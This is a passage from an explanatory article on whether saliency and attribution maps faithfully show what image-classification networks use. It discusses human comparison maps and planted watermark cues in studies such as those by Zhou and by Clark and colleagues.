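Both the people and the network may have used the curve. It singled out one of 1,000 classes for the network, but only narrowed the choice to orange, curved things for people. Agreement was no better than chance on images that looked like television static. Such images are far from ordinary photographs, on which people and networks agree much more often, but they show that people and a network can use the same region of an image for different reasons.

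Differences in the test can also make people and networks look less alike than they are. Two members of Funke's team explain in The Gradient that Ullman and colleagues tested models on minimal images chosen for people. When Funke's team instead searched for fragments that suited a network, the network's recognition dropped about as sharply as people's.

### When the right answer is known

Human maps are still the natural standard for judging whether a network uses the same image information as people. If researchers run reverse correlation on both the network and people, they don't need an attribution map. If they use one they already know is faithful, a match with the human map is strong evidence that the network uses the same information. In the invented example, a match raises the probability that the network is human-like from 0.5 to 0.9.

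Human maps can also test attribution methods when researchers know from other evidence that the network uses the region people marked. The clearest way to ensure this is to plant the cue. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coin toss, so that the species no longer predicted the label. They then altered every photograph that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. A network with near-perfect accuracy must have used the alteration, because nothing else predicted the label.

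They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 were more than 95% accurate. A faithful map of one of these accurate networks should put nearly all its weight on the altered area. When the altered area covered 40% of the image, the best method, SHAP, put 69% of its weight there on average. An even spread would have put 40% there, so SHAP found part of the cue but also put a lot of weight on pixels that carried no information about the label.

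A network may ignore a planted cue. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that reached 100% accuracy using only the planted objects near the edge of the image and ignoring those in the centre. A map that highlighted the central objects would have matched the researchers' plan but misrepresented what the network used.

A missing cue can also influence a network's answer. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch added to the training images, and it called a sheep without the patch a cow. A Grad-CAM map of that photograph couldn't highlight the missing patch. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by including every place where a cue could have appeared in the region a correct map should highlight.

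The most serious problem is that planted cues tend to stand out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a pale watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. The team then showed every network the same watermarked test images and made maps with five attribution methods.

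The watermark received about twice the average importance in all three cases, and whether it had been informative during training explained at most 3% of the variation in its importance. Yet the networks trained with the informative watermark did much worse when it stopped predicting the animal, while those trained with the uninformative one hardly changed. A researcher who had tested only networks trained with the informative watermark would have seen the watermark's high importance and concluded that the method worked.

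The third kind of network is a less clear case because, although it had never seen a watermark, its performance also dropped on test images where most of the dogs had one and most of the cats didn't. The watermark must have affected its scores, so the maps that highlighted it may have been partly correct. Clark and colleagues also didn't test plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Still, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also found that maps can point to a planted cue that the network doesn't use.

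Maps may also be poor at showing how much a network relies on a cue. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras with watermarks on varying shares of the training images. As the share rose above 25%, the watermark's effect on accuracy grew from 3.6% to 50%, meaning the network had come to depend on it completely. But the watermark's average rank among 12 image segments moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5.

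A fair planted-cue test therefore needs a second network that saw the same cue but couldn't learn anything from it. The cue also shouldn't stand out, as Clark and colleagues recommend, so that a method can't find it just by tracing edges. A match would then be much more informative. In the invented example, knowing that the network uses the marked region raises the probability of faithfulness only to 0.6, because the edge-tracing map matches so often. If a fainter cue cut that map's chance of a match from 0.6 to 0.1, the same match would raise the probability to 0.9.
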